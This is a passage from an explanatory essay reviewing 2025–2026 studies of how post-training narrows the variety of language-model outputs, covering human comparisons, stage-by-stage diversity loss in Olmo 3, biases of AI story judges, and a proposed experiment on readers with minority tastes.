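This study does have a human comparison, from surveys in which US undergraduates listed members of a category. Across 20 categories, the most popular answer made up 36% of people's first answers on average, compared with 69% for the models. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories.

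| Category | Answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 31% | 95% |
| Fruit | Orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Country | United States | 66% | 0.2% |

The second and third rows look like the predicted loss. If models answered as people do, about 116 of their 828 answers for a fruit would have been "orange", and only three were. (Models may leave out tomatoes because a tomato is botanically a fruit, but oranges have no such excuse.)

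The last row doesn't fit the prediction, because the answer that disappeared was the majority's. Parikh also gave each model one vote in the 14 categories with complete human data, and the models' favorite matched people's favorite in only five. The models agree with each other much more than people do, but often on a word that most people wouldn't choose, so amplified majority taste can't be the whole explanation.

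The students answered around 2004, and other people might choose differently. Naming a fruit also doesn't mean liking it. The census shows that a common human answer can almost vanish from model output, but it doesn't show whether anyone minds.

Asking for something different restored only a little variety. When asked for an unusual fruit, 44 of the models together named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

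### Where training loses variety

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant in stages. They start with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers, then use preference training, often with DPO, and then reinforcement learning. A consensus judge can do harm directly only in the later stages, so it matters which stage removes the variety.

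Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks and measured variety by how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table shows how much variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

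| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | | | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss. The Think version imitated answers from just two AI models, while Instruct imitated a broader mix. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, and the broader examples restored some of the variety, leaving a 38-point loss.

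Preference training is the stage most like training against a consensus judge, and a GPT model labeled some of Instruct's preference pairs. This stage removed about 37% of Instruct's remaining variety and about 11% of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think having little variety left to lose. That doesn't explain why Think lost a smaller share of what remained, which may be due to the preference pairs. The reinforcement learning stage provides little evidence about taste because it rewarded answers that software could check.

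On creative writing, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 clearly different ones, and the finished models' stories to about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but won only about half its comparisons. Trained models probably write better stories for most readers, since base models often ramble. But the 97% comes from a judge that matches majority taste, so it can't show whether some readers lost a kind of story they liked.

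For tasks with right answers, the researchers could separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. On one test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers, compared with less than 10% on one coding test. Doing the same for stories would mean asking readers which of the lost stories they would have wanted. Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures can show that the range of answers has narrowed, but not which perspectives have been lost.

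### Whether base models already converge

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that the narrowing happens earlier in training. They ran the Infinity-Chat requests through two model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so. The requests that produced the most uniform answers were the same at every stage.

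They then asked whether fine-tuning creates these favorites or reveals them. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. The examples never mentioned time, doubt, nostalgia or language, yet the model came to favor one metaphor for each. Next, they added one example per topic:

- When the added example used the model's existing favorite, that metaphor took between 48% and 92% of the answers.
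- When it used the sixth most common metaphor, that metaphor took 1% to 12%.
- When it compared time to a sandwich, the model never picked up the idea, and the river stayed on top with 48%.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies convergence but can't introduce it. The claim that it can't introduce convergence is too strong, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor about time were enough to teach a model the metaphor. Real training sets contain millions of examples and could easily repeat an idea that often.

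Base models converged on similar answers without further training when the prompt resembled a chatbot's reply. Asked to complete "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama gave varied answers, from a rubber band to a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added in front, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. Two other base models settled on a thief. So a base model can answer in both varied and conventional ways, and an assistant's tone brings out the conventional one.

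Parikh found evidence that models learn some preferences early and others during fine-tuning. When given the models' six or so most common answers in a category, base models ranked the overall favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But when asked to pick any word, the largest Olmo base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 tries. After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the top answer, at 14%, and later training stages reduced it to 2%.

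The two stage-by-stage studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Karouzos and colleagues found that the examples determine when variety falls and how sharply, but Think and Instruct ended with nearly the same amount of variety. That is expected if both were falling back on outputs the base model already favored.

If most of the narrowing happens before any judge scores anything, the consensus judge is not its main cause in these models. The judge could still matter, though. Training against a reward multiplies the starting odds, so an early narrowing would carry through to the final mix. A shared taste could also enter through the fine-tuning examples, since many were written by other AI models that had usually been through preference training too. None of these studies tested that possibility.

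### Examples written by people

Supervised fine-tuning can also restore variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If $p_a$ is the probability of answer $a$, it is

$$C = \sum_a p_a^2$$

The ratio is the probability that two of the model's answers match, divided by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are less varied. If 70% of readers prefer a ghost story and 30% a comic one, two readers match with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A model that always picks the ghost story matches itself every time, so its ratio is 1/0.58, or about 1.7.

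Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys, with each respondent's demographic group given in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on too few examples could move the ratio further from 1, though. For the model that started closest to 1, it rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

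They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's. A model that has learned the distribution of human answers well enough must therefore give answers about as varied as people's. This doesn't contradict the Olmo results, because Olmo's Think version imitated two AI models, while these models imitated thousands of people.

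A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that a model preserves minority tastes. If 70% of readers prefer the ghost story and 30% prefer the comic one, a model that picks them in the reverse proportions has the same collision probability, 0.58, so its ratio is exactly 1. To rule this out, the model's distribution has to match the human one.

The method would also be harder to apply to fiction. Skobelev and colleagues tested it on surveys and computer code, where thousands of people had answered the same questions, but few story prompts have that many human responses. What people write may also differ from what they like to read. If a developer then trained the model against a consensus judge, the narrowing could start again.

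### Whether judges reward predictable stories

Training that makes a model's stories more predictable may also teach the model to prefer predictable stories. Using it as a judge would then reinforce the narrowing in the next model. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether training creates this preference in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The model from each training stage wrote short stories and judged stories by the other family.

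The models' writing became more predictable after training. Predictability was measured by average surprise, the logarithm of perplexity. When scored by a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than those of their own base model, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising.

As judges, the trained models barely changed in how much they preferred predictable stories. Each chose the better story in 200 pairs, and the researchers estimated how much its choices depended on predictability, holding length fixed. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. Because there were only ten story prompts, growth of about five points is still possible on the pairs that differed most.

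Training changed other habits much more:

- **Length.** When asked which story was more creative, judges from both families increasingly chose the longer one. When asked which was better, Zephyr's judges again leaned further toward longer stories, while OLMo-2's leaned further toward shorter ones.
- **Display order.** Swapping the order of the two stories changed the OLMo-2 base model's probability of choosing a given story by 15 points on average, and the fully trained model's by 37. For Zephyr, the change rose from 15 points to 21. These figures are for the question about creativity.
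- **The word "creative".** Base models chose a real story over a scrambled copy of itself 88% to 95% of the time when asked which was more creative. Trained models did so 13% to 48% of the time. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled copy in 87% of cases. Asked which was "better", every judge chose the real story at least 88% of the time.

A developer who used one of these judges to train a writing model would risk rewarding length or nonsense more than predictability. Current judges are far larger and may not have exactly the same habits, but developers can easily test any judge on scrambled copies of a text.

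In Nik Khah and Bahreini's main experiment, the two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, so a judge that liked less predictable stories would look the same as one that liked stories from a particular stage. They tried to fix this by producing pairs from a single model that differed only in predictability, but couldn't. Raising the temperature made stories less predictable but also made some of them incoherent, and when the researchers read eight pairs blind, they preferred the more predictable story in six. Part of what looks like a taste for the conventional may therefore be a reasonable dislike of incoherent stories.

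Even a judge that is neutral about predictability could still choose the ghost story every time.

### Nobody seems to have asked the readers

No published experiment seems to have trained a model against a consensus judge and then measured how satisfied readers with minority tastes are with the result, on stories or anything else. Training of this kind is fairly common. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a small model trained to write 1,000-word stories under the supervision of Claude Opus 4.1, which scored each story out of 100. *RLMR* (2025) combines a reward model for writing with checks on whether the story follows instructions. It reports winning 45.5% of comparisons with a model trained on the writing reward alone, but that win rate doesn't show whether the same readers' preferences lose every time.

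Experiments that do separate a minority from a majority have mostly used simulated people:

- **Short and cheerful answers.** In *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the majority values only brevity and the minority values brevity and a positive tone. A formula scores each answer for each group. The method raised the minority's average score without lowering the majority's, but these two tastes don't conflict.
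- **Three lengths.** In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), three groups of 20 simulated raters prefer concise, detailed or technical answers, and follow their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The study holds the base language model fixed while the reward model learns, so its subject is how rewards combine preferences.

Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play both of their groups, and Ma and colleagues graded trained models against users' rubrics without asking the users. In all these tests, the researchers or an AI model decided what the minority wanted.

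Evidence from real people is less direct. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work showing that a trained model's behavior can change with the raters' demographic mix and with how developers handle disagreement. This makes it plausible that some groups lose out, but the work doesn't measure the loss. Gârbacea cites evidence that models mispredict minority annotators' judgments, but how much worse the resulting answers are for those people depends on how closely training follows the judge's score.

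### How to test it

A direct test would need readers whose tastes are known before any training begins. It could run as follows:

1. **Find the readers.** Each reader makes nine choices between a ghost story and a comic one of similar quality, and nine more with new stories a few weeks later. Readers who favor the same kind both times count as having a stable taste.
2. **Train the models.** Researchers start four copies of one model. They leave the first alone and train the second on an AI judge's verdicts. The third learns from all the readers' individual choices, and the fourth only from the minority's.
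3. **Write the stories.** Every model answers prompts that don't mention a genre, and others that ask for comedy.
4. **Ask the readers.** Without knowing which model wrote what, each reader compares a trained model's stories with the untrained copy's and rates how much they enjoyed both. The researchers report the results separately for ghost fans and comedy fans.

The repeat session in the first step matters because one set of choices labels some people wrongly. Suppose 30% of readers are comedy fans and everyone picks their favorite kind 80% of the time. If the researchers sort readers by the majority of five choices, about one in eight of the supposed comedy fans will be ghost fans. With nine choices, fewer than one in twenty will be. Mislabelled readers make the two groups look more alike, so an experiment that relies on one set of choices could miss a real loss.

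"Served worse" also needs a definition, because better prose could hide a loss of variety. Suppose 80% of ghost fans and 60% of comedy fans prefer the trained model's stories to the untrained copy's. Training has then helped comedy fans overall, but less than it helped ghost fans. Comedy fans might also have gained more from the model trained on their own choices, so comparing the two trained models would show what they missed.

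Comparing the model trained on the AI judge's verdicts with the one trained on everyone's choices would help locate the cause. If comedy fans are less satisfied with the first, the judge's labels don't capture their taste. If they are equally dissatisfied with both, the likelier cause is a weak penalty or a lopsided starting model, which researchers could check by retraining with a larger β. If comedy fans are happy whenever the prompt asks for comedy, the loss affects only what the model writes by default.

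The experiment is practical for common minority tastes. About 55 readers in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between the groups, if each reader makes 20 comparisons and readers within a group differ by about 15 points in how often they prefer the trained model. If 30% of people are comedy fans, finding 55 of them means screening about 185 people, but a taste shared by 5% would mean screening about 1,100. At 500 words a story, 20 comparisons take nearly an hour and a half of reading, and each additional trained model adds the same amount unless different readers judge it.
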